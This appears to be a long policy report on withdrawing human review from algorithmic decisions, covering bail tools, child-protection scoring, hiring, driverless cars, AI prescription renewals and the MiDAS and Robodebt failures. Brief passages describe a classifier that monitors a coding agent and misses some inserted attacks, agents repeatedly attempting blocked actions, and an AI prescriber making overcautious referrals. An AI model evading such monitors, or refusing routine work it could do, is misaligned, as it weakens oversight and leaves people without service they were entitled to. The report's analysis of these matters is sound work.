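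Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. The study also found that racial bias persisted. The result for low-risk offenders is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall reduction, because their total includes the high-scoring defendants whose sentences got longer.

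### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers had to separate the effect of the tool from everything else happening in the courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran an experiment. For a random half of bail hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores calculated from the arrestee's age and criminal history but not race or gender. The assessment also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used 1,891 of these cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the assessment and the assessment alone.

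Randomisation makes it possible to work around the missing outcomes by subtraction. Cash bail is unnecessary if the arrestee would have behaved well on a signature bond. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 arrestees, of whom an unknown number *N* would behave well. If the judge without the score gives signature bonds to 600 of these *N*, the other *N* − 600 get unnecessary cash bail. If the judge with the score gives signature bonds to 620, the number is *N* − 620. Because *N* is the same in both halves apart from chance, the score has prevented 20 unnecessary orders. Arrestees whom the judge let go and who then missed court or reoffended can be counted directly.

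In the real trial, the score did not significantly change the judge's errors. The judge set cash bail in about 25 per cent of cases without the score and 26 per cent with it.

The score alone was harder to assess because it never decided anyone's bail. Replacing the judge with the score would change the decision only where the two disagreed. In the half of the trial where the judge did not see the score, they disagreed in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond against the recommendation, and court records show how the arrestee then behaved. The outcome under a signature bond is unknown only for the other 89, where the judge was harsher than the score recommended. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate limits on how much better or worse the score alone might have been.

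Following the score would have led to cash bail in about 36 per cent of these cases, and significantly more of it would have been unnecessary, especially for non-white arrestees. Despite being harsher, the score generally did not identify significantly more of the people who went on to skip court or commit a crime. Removing the judge would have made bail less fair in Dane County, even though the formula never used race.

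These data are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The comparison also depends on the rule that turns scores into recommendations, which reflects how much risk a county will tolerate. A more tolerant county's rule would recommend cash bail less often. Someone who thinks a missed offender is far worse than an unnecessary night in jail might also rank the three arrangements differently. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. It found some signs that the score widened the gap between men and women, by making the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

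Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court's average results can hide the fact that only a few of its reviewers improve on the algorithm.

### A faulty score on a child-protection hotline

Staff on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or reported again. Staff see one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

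For a time, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros, and staff saw wrong scores on real calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They still paid attention to the tool in general. After it arrived, the investigation rate rose from 65 to 77 per cent for the reports with the highest removal scores and fell from 61 to 49 per cent for the rest.

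Two years later, the same researchers published a fuller analysis (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) comparing reports that should have had the same score. Their regression implies that the odds of an investigation were about 70 per cent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If staff had only corrected for the error, the odds would have been equal. The affected families were probably more worrying in ways that the correct score would also have missed. The researchers warn that the fault did not occur at random, so this is weaker evidence than a planted error would provide. Staff also showed some automation bias, as the odds of an investigation fell by about 20 per cent when the fault removed the flag that called for a supervisor's approval.

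Staff could resist the wrong scores because they had heard the caller's account and could open the family's records themselves. A reviewer who sees only a score and a button has no other information to check the score against.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues then compared the staff's decisions with those the score alone would have produced, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the staff, and would have been 20 under the score alone. Fogliato and colleagues also found smaller disparities with staff than with the score alone. They found no significant change from the years before the tool, so the staff had kept the tool from widening the disparities.

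A smaller gap does not prove that staff chose the right families. Nobody visits the home when staff screen out a report, so the county can't count the children it wrongly left alone. After the county began using the tool, the share of investigated reports that led to services for the family rose from 14 to 17 per cent, which suggests that the tool helped staff choose which reports to investigate.

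Critics object to relying on staff in this way. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that a tool meant to improve decisions made them more complicated and left call screeners to correct its bias. It also warns that risk scores draw attention away from the social conditions that bring poor families to the agency. The score predicts removals and repeat reports, which depend partly on how the agency, teachers and neighbours treat a family. If they have been quicker to suspect Black parents, an accurate prediction will reproduce that suspicion. The county also has less reason to fix the score as long as staff keep the final figures looking acceptable.

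A tool can also make staff decisions fairer. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at another child-protection service, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children rather than with a stereotype.

### Employers who thought people were deciding

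In all these agencies, a person really did make the decisions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many of them, by contrast, were probably making *solely automated decisions*, the legal term for decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. Most had thought that their tools only supported human decisions, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

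An employer could easily make this mistake. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reported that automation was most common in the early filtering of candidates. Suppose a tool ranks 2,000 applications and a recruiter carefully reads the top 100. The recruiter has made real decisions about 100 people, and the tool has rejected the other 1,900. The ICO expects employers who include meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage.

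The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them, so its finding can't be turned into a rate for British employers. If anything, companies that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than most. The finding also isn't evidence that the tools discriminated, or that reviewers who actually read the applications would have chosen more fairly, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment gives reason to doubt that they would. But an employer whose recruiters never look at the rejected applications has no human decisions to compare with the tool's, and it won't find out how those applicants would have done the job.

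### Why the findings conflict

The final gap between two groups is *m* + *r*. The first part, *m*, is what the gap would be if the machine's recommendation always took effect. The second, *r*, is the amount reviewers add when they change more recommendations in one group's favour than in the other's, and it can be negative. Three of the comparisons give figures for both parts, in percentage points.

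| Gap | Tool alone (*m*) | People using the tool (*m* + *r*) | Reviewers' contribution (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: Black defendants' lower chance of lenient bail | 3.3 | 9.3 | +6.0 |
| Virginia: rise in young defendants' relative chance of incarceration | 15 | 4 | −11 |
| Allegheny: Black children's higher chance of investigation | 20 | 9 | −11 |

The override rate does not determine *r*, because reviewers who change only 5 per cent of recommendations can add a lot to the gap if the changes all favour one group.

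Reviewers seem to narrow a gap between groups when they have relevant information that the tool lacks, like the hotline staff, or when they apply a principle that its designers left out, like the Virginia judges who were lenient with the young. They widen it when their own habits or incentives differ by group, or when the reviewers who serve one group respond to the tool differently from those who serve another. Reviewers in the same office can do both. They may also have very little effect. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far. This evidence doesn't support a general rule that human review is fair or unfair, and an agency can't assume that findings from another agency, with different staff and a different tool, apply to its own.

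### Measuring by group before the reviewer leaves

An office that plans to withdraw human approval therefore has a duty to find out first how its reviewers affect each group's outcomes. Otherwise it may remove the only check on a biased system, as Allegheny County would have done, and it would be imposing that risk on people who had no say in the decision.

It also has to do this before the change, because once officials in the benefits office stop signing claims, the office will have only the system's figures. While they still sign every claim, each file contains both the system's recommendation and the official's decision. Suppose the system would refuse 18 per cent of claims from people who applied in a second language and 12 per cent of the rest, and that the rates after review are 14 and 11 per cent. The officials have cut the gap from 6 points to 3, and letting the system decide would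 return it to 6.

Refusal rates don't show which refusals were wrong. A benefits office can find out more easily than a court, because an official can check a random sample of refused claims from each group to see whether the claimants were entitled to the money. Where the right answer depends on what a person would have done, the office needs a trial more like the one in Dane County, which randomly determines whether the reviewer sees the recommendation. If that is impossible, researchers can use the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull show. The most lenient judges release the largest share of defendants, so their cases help researchers estimate how defendants of each race would behave if judges released them all. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah that also recorded all the information judges had at the time,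 which makes it less likely that an unrecorded fact explains their decisions.

The office should make the comparison across all its reviewers and districts, since Kentucky's gap hardly showed within any one judge's cases. It should look at age, sex and disability as well as race, and at the rates as well as the gap between them, because a system can treat two groups equally by refusing more people in both. It should also repeat the measurement, since judges in Kentucky and Virginia appeared to use the tools less over time.

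If the reviewers narrow a gap, the office should find out what information they use that the system lacks. It can then fix the system and measure again, or keep a person on the cases where the difference arises. If the reviewers widen the gap, removing them may be fairer, provided the system doesn't make more serious errors of its own. It would be wrong for the office to keep biased reviewers for years while it waits for perfect data, but it can compare the two sets of decisions with little more than the files it already has.

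After the change, the office can continue the comparison only if officials still decide a random sample of claims from each group without seeing the system's answer. The sample has to be larger when errors are rarer or the group is smaller.

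## Where human approval has been withdrawn in stages

A benefits office that has measured what its reviewers add still has to choose how to withdraw them. *Staged autonomy* means withdrawing human approval in steps that each depend on evidence and can be reversed. Regulators and companies have tried versions of it with driverless cars, medical software and coding agents. Public authorities control the steps for the cars and medical software, while the change to the coding agent discussed here was made by the company that sells it.

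### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. Under the rules in force while Waymo and Cruise were expanding, a company first tested with a trained employee at the wheel. It had to report collisions and, once a year, how often the car had stopped driving itself or the employee had taken over. To test without a driver, the company had to certify that it had already tried the cars in conditions like those they would meet. It also had to keep a communication link to each car, notify local authorities, and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. A second regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, decided whether the company could carry passengers and charge them.

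These permits set no maximum crash rate. The company certified that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe, and officials reviewed the application. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, received the state's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018. In August 2023, it won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

One reason not to set a crash rate is that serious crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. No company could do that before removing its drivers, so the best evidence came afterwards. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, published in 2025,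 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that the company's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities, and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries. The second figure is based on very few crashes.

Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and they had to estimate how many human crashes nobody reports. Even so, the differences are too large for either problem to explain easily. The study compared Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, however, and not with the same cars with an attentive employee on board. It is good evidence that the driverless service is safer than human driving, but it can't show whether removing the employee cost anything. (The employee isn't always attentive, as a fatal crash of an Uber test car showed in 2018.)

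Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had the same permission as Waymo for less than three months. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the employees did not mention the dragging and showed a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

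Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver after the suspension, so it went back to the first stage. It then took all its cars off the road, and later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California could reverse its decision quickly once it had the facts, but for most of those 22 days it depended on Cruise to supply them.

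Texas required no permit when Tesla began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. Tesla chose when to start offering some rides there with no employee in the car, and did so in January 2026. In California at that time, Tesla had a permit only for testing with a driver, and its ride service used human drivers.

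### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any change in vision, so patients need regular screening. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that reads photographs of the retina in a primary-care clinic and indicates whether the patient should see a specialist. No doctor has to interpret the photographs first.

The system did not go through a supervised phase in which doctors approved each result and then gradually stopped. The evidence came from a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, which Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. They compared the system's results with the judgement of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. They required in advance that the system detect more than 85 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5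 per cent of the others. It achieved 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. At that rate, it would still miss about 13 in 100 patients with more than mild disease, and a clinic might not see some of them again for a year.

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. This makes sense because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph has no way to check the result. Liability also gives the maker a financial reason to keep the system accurate after the trial. A clinic that receives a correct result but never arranges the referral is still responsible for that failure.

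### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying a more gradual approach with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for $4 each. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It can then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must send complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

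Utah law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but a 2024 law lets the state's AI office and the relevant regulator suspend such rules for a limited experiment. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, set out three phases.

| Phase | Which renewals a doctor reviews | Original length | Measures added |
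|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All, before they reach the pharmacy | First 250 patients | Share the AI approves, doctors' agreement with it, technical success |
| 2 | All, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | 5 to 10 per cent each month | Ongoing | Patient satisfaction, speed |

The agreement named these measures but set no pass marks for them. The 250 patients could also have been mostly people taking blood-pressure tablets, although the list of about 190 medicines includes blood thinners and antidepressants. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats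 irregular heartbeats.

Reviewing 250 prescriptions will reveal a common fault but may easily miss a rare one. If the true rate of dangerous renewals were 1.2 per cent, doctors would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 250. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 dangerous ones. A Doctronic founder told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. The second phase therefore matters, but its review comes after the prescription has gone out, when the patient may already have taken the medicine.

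Accounts of that phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10 per cent of cases, but the signed agreement requires a doctor to review every case.

### How much agreement with doctors proves

Results from the first five months look encouraging. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The AI sent the other 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 per cent of these referrals overly cautious.

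For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor questioned about 65 of them, and in about 22 cases neither doctor was satisfied with the information the AI had gathered. The AI also referred about 87 patients whom it probably could have helped itself.

The 97 per cent figure is biased upwards, because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned. Nobody rechecked the roughly 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, so a dangerous one that the first doctor missed would count as agreement. The reviewers work for Doctronic. They also see the AI's recommendation, which makes automation bias likely. Planting some unsuitable renewals among the requests would show how many the doctors catch.

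*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the state's medical licensing board, makes a fairer comparison. It reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is useful because doctors often differ on whether a prescription renewal needs another blood test. But two doctors can agree and both be wrong. The eye-screening trial avoided this problem by using a reference better than an ordinary reviewer's opinion. Utah has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data.

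The presentation treats the AI's caution as a good sign. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. That might spare many patients a delay, and going without medicine is dangerous too. But the system used in the later phases would then no longer be the one the doctors had checked. The state should want doctors to review a new batch of cases after any substantial change of this kind, at least for the medicines it affects.

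Utah's newer pilots have stricter conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Nolla Health can apply for the second stage only after its app, which prescribes creams and gels for acne, reaches at least 95 per cent agreement with doctors and misses none of the warning signs that should stop a prescription. Doctronic's two agreement figures, 91 and 97 per cent, fall on either side of that threshold, so the threshold means little until the regulator also defines what counts as agreement.

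### Who was asked, and who can stop it

Utah's medical licensing board learned about Doctronic from the news. In March 2026, the board's chair, Alan Smith, told a meeting that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The state refused. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

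That was a reasonable argument against suspending the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would follow it. The American College of Physicians made the same objection, that a request for more tablets may be when a doctor notices a patient getting worse. Doctronic's answer, in its proposal to the state, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be more thorough than what many patients get now. The state had not measured this in its early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The update reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit.

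Consulting the board earlier seems to have helped the next company, Nolla. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the board before launch and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions.

Patients get better notice than the board did. Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell them that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain to the state, and they must acknowledge this. Doctronic isn't required to tell them whether a doctor will check the renewal, even though that is what changes between phases. The doctor who first prescribed the medicine has no say in whether the AI can renew it. Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, told the board that individual doctors couldn't opt out because the choice belonged to the patient.

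The office can change or end the pilot at any time, but the original agreement lists no event that would automatically restore the requirement for a doctor's approval. In the newer acne and physiotherapy pilots, a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure automatically restores it, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. An automatic rule is better because officials who have publicly defended a pilot may hesitate to reverse it.

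It is less clear who is to blame for mistakes here than in eye screening. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents as proof of "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But the name offers less protection than it appears to, because in the office's agreement the licensing division promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they left to the AI, if they had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet worked out whether the company would have the same responsibility as a doctor.

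Press reports in January 2026 described AI in Utah's pilot renewing prescriptions without doctors, but in July the company still only expected to start doing so soon, according to Perrone (2026) in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. In October a doctor still had to approve every recommendation, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the pilot. The first 12-month term also ended that month, and any extension needed a new decision by the state. The pilot so far provides evidence about how to prepare for withdrawing approval, but not about what happens afterwards.

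### Programmers who stopped approving by themselves

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could stop approving its actions by changing a setting, without anyone's permission. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

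Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is the move from in the loop to on the loop. These users seem to have made the shift gradually as they learned what the agent could do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as small.

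On either reading, we don't know whether people interrupted at the right moments. A user may stop the agent to keep it from deleting a database, or because they have thought of a better file name. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since people who had bad experiences with the agent probably gave up well before their 750th session. The data show that experienced users did some monitoring, but can't show that it worked as well as approval.

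By August 2026, human approval had become a weak check. Users accepted 97 per cent of permission prompts, and many avoided the prompts altogether. Almost half of the active users of Anthropic's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, according to the company's June figures, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

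These figures change the baseline for judging automation. If a classifier took over, a developer who had switched off the checks in March would gain a safeguard, while one who carefully read every command would lose some oversight. Anthropic acknowledged this loss when auto mode was still optional, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which called it "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

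### A default changed by the vendor

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, would become the default a week later for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Its evidence included the experiment in which paid testers refused few dangerous commands, and a comparison of real sessions from May and June. The comparison covered sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

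This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind was flagged. If its systems had flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differed this much, but the published figures don't rule it out.

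Anthropic paid for some outside testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Still, Anthropic built both the agent and the classifier, chose most of the measures and decided that the results were good enough.

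How much users consented is debatable. Those who had never chosen a mode saw a notice in the product, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. Those who had chosen another default might get a prompt asking if they wanted to switch, and pinned settings did not change. Anyone could switch back with a keyboard shortcut. Auto mode remained optional for corporate customers at first so that their administrators had time to review the change, and Anthropic promised to notify these customers before making it the default. In October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

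The new default is probably safer for users who were clicking through prompts, and many of them might have kept the weaker protection if Anthropic had asked for active consent. The careful users are the ones who need to notice the message and change the setting back, and many probably will. But a week is a short time to learn that a machine will now approve another machine's actions on your computer, and Anthropic could have given individuals the same month or so that it gave companies.

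In this setting, Claude Code automatically goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. This is useful for catching an agent that keeps attempting things it shouldn't, but it doesn't help when the classifier mistakenly allows a dangerous action.

### Permit, pilot and product setting

| | Driverless cars in California | Doctronic in Utah | Auto mode in Claude Code |
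|---|---|---|---|
| Who allows the next step | Two public regulators | The state's AI office and licensing division | Anthropic, or the user |
| Evidence before the step | Supervised testing and the company's certification | Agreement between the AI and the company's doctors | Anthropic's experiment and usage data, with some outside tests |
| Who hears about it | Local authorities and the public | Each patient, who must acknowledge the notice | Each user, through a notice in the product |
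| Way back | Regulators suspend the permit | The state changes or ends the agreement | The user changes the setting, or repeated blocks restore the prompts |

The public permit is the slowest of the three, which suits a risk to people who never agreed to it, such as the pedestrian in San Francisco, who wasn't a Cruise customer. Patients in Utah choose to use Doctronic, although that choice is not entirely free if they use it because no doctor is available nearby. The user of a coding agent accepts the new setting, but the agent might delete or publish data belonging to the user's customers, who receive no notice. A product setting is a reasonable way to hand over control of a hobby project, but a poor way to hand over control of records at a hospital or benefits office. Those organisations should make their own decision and be able to explain it to the people affected.

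Oversight by a public body also doesn't guarantee good evidence. California relied on companies to certify their own cars, and Utah's first agreement had no pass marks, while Anthropic ran a large experiment with a known right answer. But the regulators had the power to refuse the next step, and they used it. Cruise lost its permits, and Doctronic was still in its first phase ten months after launch. Anthropic could also have declined to change its default if the results had been bad, but nobody outside the company could have made it wait.

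Restoring human approval gets harder as the human role shrinks. A programmer can turn the approval prompts back on in a second, but that doesn't recover files the agent has already deleted. Cruise could return to testing with drivers only if it still had trained drivers. Doctronic's doctors can review every renewal while the pilot is small, but if full review has to resume after the pilot has grown to tens of thousands of patients, the company will need many more doctors that same week. The benefits office needs only an afternoon to restore the rule that an official must sign every claim, but it will also have to find nineteen officials who still know how to decide claims.

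## Failures after human review was reduced and who answered for them

For 22 months, the computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency found people guilty of fraud, in most cases without anyone at the agency looking at the file. In August 2015, the agency had to bring staff back into these decisions. Inquiries, audits, court records and one company's own report document this failure and four others. In three of the five, the people harmed were claimants much like those in the benefits office.

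### Michigan: fraud findings by computer

Agency staff used to decide whether someone had lied to get unemployment benefits. From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, could do so alone. It compared the earnings reported by claimants and employers, and opened a fraud case when they didn't match. According to the claimants' allegations, as summarised by a federal appeals court in 2019, the system then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and counted a failure to answer within ten days as fraud. Many of the accused had gone back to work, so they had no reason to check that account. Some cases dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

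Northern Express described a part-time worker who had to report her pay every week but received it every two weeks, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported her actual weekly earnings, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She needed 18 months to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds, according to a document submitted to the Maryland General Assembly. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

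The state later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. In another 22,589 cases, the computer had started the case and then referred it to an investigator, and the state reversed 44 per cent of these. (The better-known error rate of 93 per cent comes from the first review, which covered about 22,000 computer-only cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).)

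The error rate was about half as high when a person took part, but the investigators' judgement may not explain all of the difference. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), cases in the second group also included contact with the claimant. Claimants who reply can correct mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice, whether a person or a computer then makes the decision.

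Even with an investigator involved, 44 per cent is a terrible result. The agency's interim figures, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), help explain it. In 72 per cent of the reversals in this group, the agency had spread a claimant's quarterly wages evenly over every week of the quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have worked in March. An investigator who accepted this method would repeat the computer's mistake.

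A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency reversed the averaging cases when employers did not supply weekly figures, which happened often. According to the final review, most people whose findings were reversed had received too much but had not intended fraud. The penalty still seriously wronged them, because it made an honest mistake five times as expensive.

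Unemployment lawyers noticed a surge in appeals. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in 2016 that the agency's fraud accusations were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, and that poor notice had caused people to miss the deadline for appealing. But very few people appealed, and appeals resolved only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the period, or about 7 per cent.

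The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's director moved to "special projects". The new head of unemployment insurance said that her approach was "not to place blame or take credit". The state set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and those who sued it waited nearly nine years for a further $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Australia: 20,000 notices a week

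Australia's welfare agency had long compared the income that recipients declared with tax records. Staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, the agency's system contacted recipients automatically, and they had to explain the mismatch. If they couldn't, the system calculated a debt from their average income. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a legal magazine.

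Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the second half while truthfully declaring no income. His tax record shows only the annual total. Spread over 26 fortnights, that total is A$1,000 each, so he appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight he was on benefits. To disprove this he needs old payslips, perhaps from an employer that has closed. Robodebt covered payments going back to 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023.

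Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The Commission heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the pilot, that using averages in this way was not lawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts how the scheme continued despite many tribunal rulings against it and inquiries by several oversight bodies. The agency could accept each defeat, cancel that person's debt and keep using the same method for everyone else. The tribunal's first tier didn't publish its decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. The government gave up the method in November 2019, when it conceded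 a test case in the Federal Court.

According to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the government settled a class action over the Robodebt scheme in 2020 and reduced the debts to zero, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised. Morrison had proposed the scheme in 2015 as minister for social services. The Royal Commission found that he had not made sure it was lawful, a finding he rejects. In 2024, the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. The four who still worked in the public service received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions. In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

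### The Netherlands: a risk score without reasons

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013, it used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. Without a specific concern to check, they could only search the whole file for something wrong, and a family's childcare paperwork for a year may well have a missing signature or show a late payment.

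One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. Officials also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud, so the discrimination did not come only from the model.

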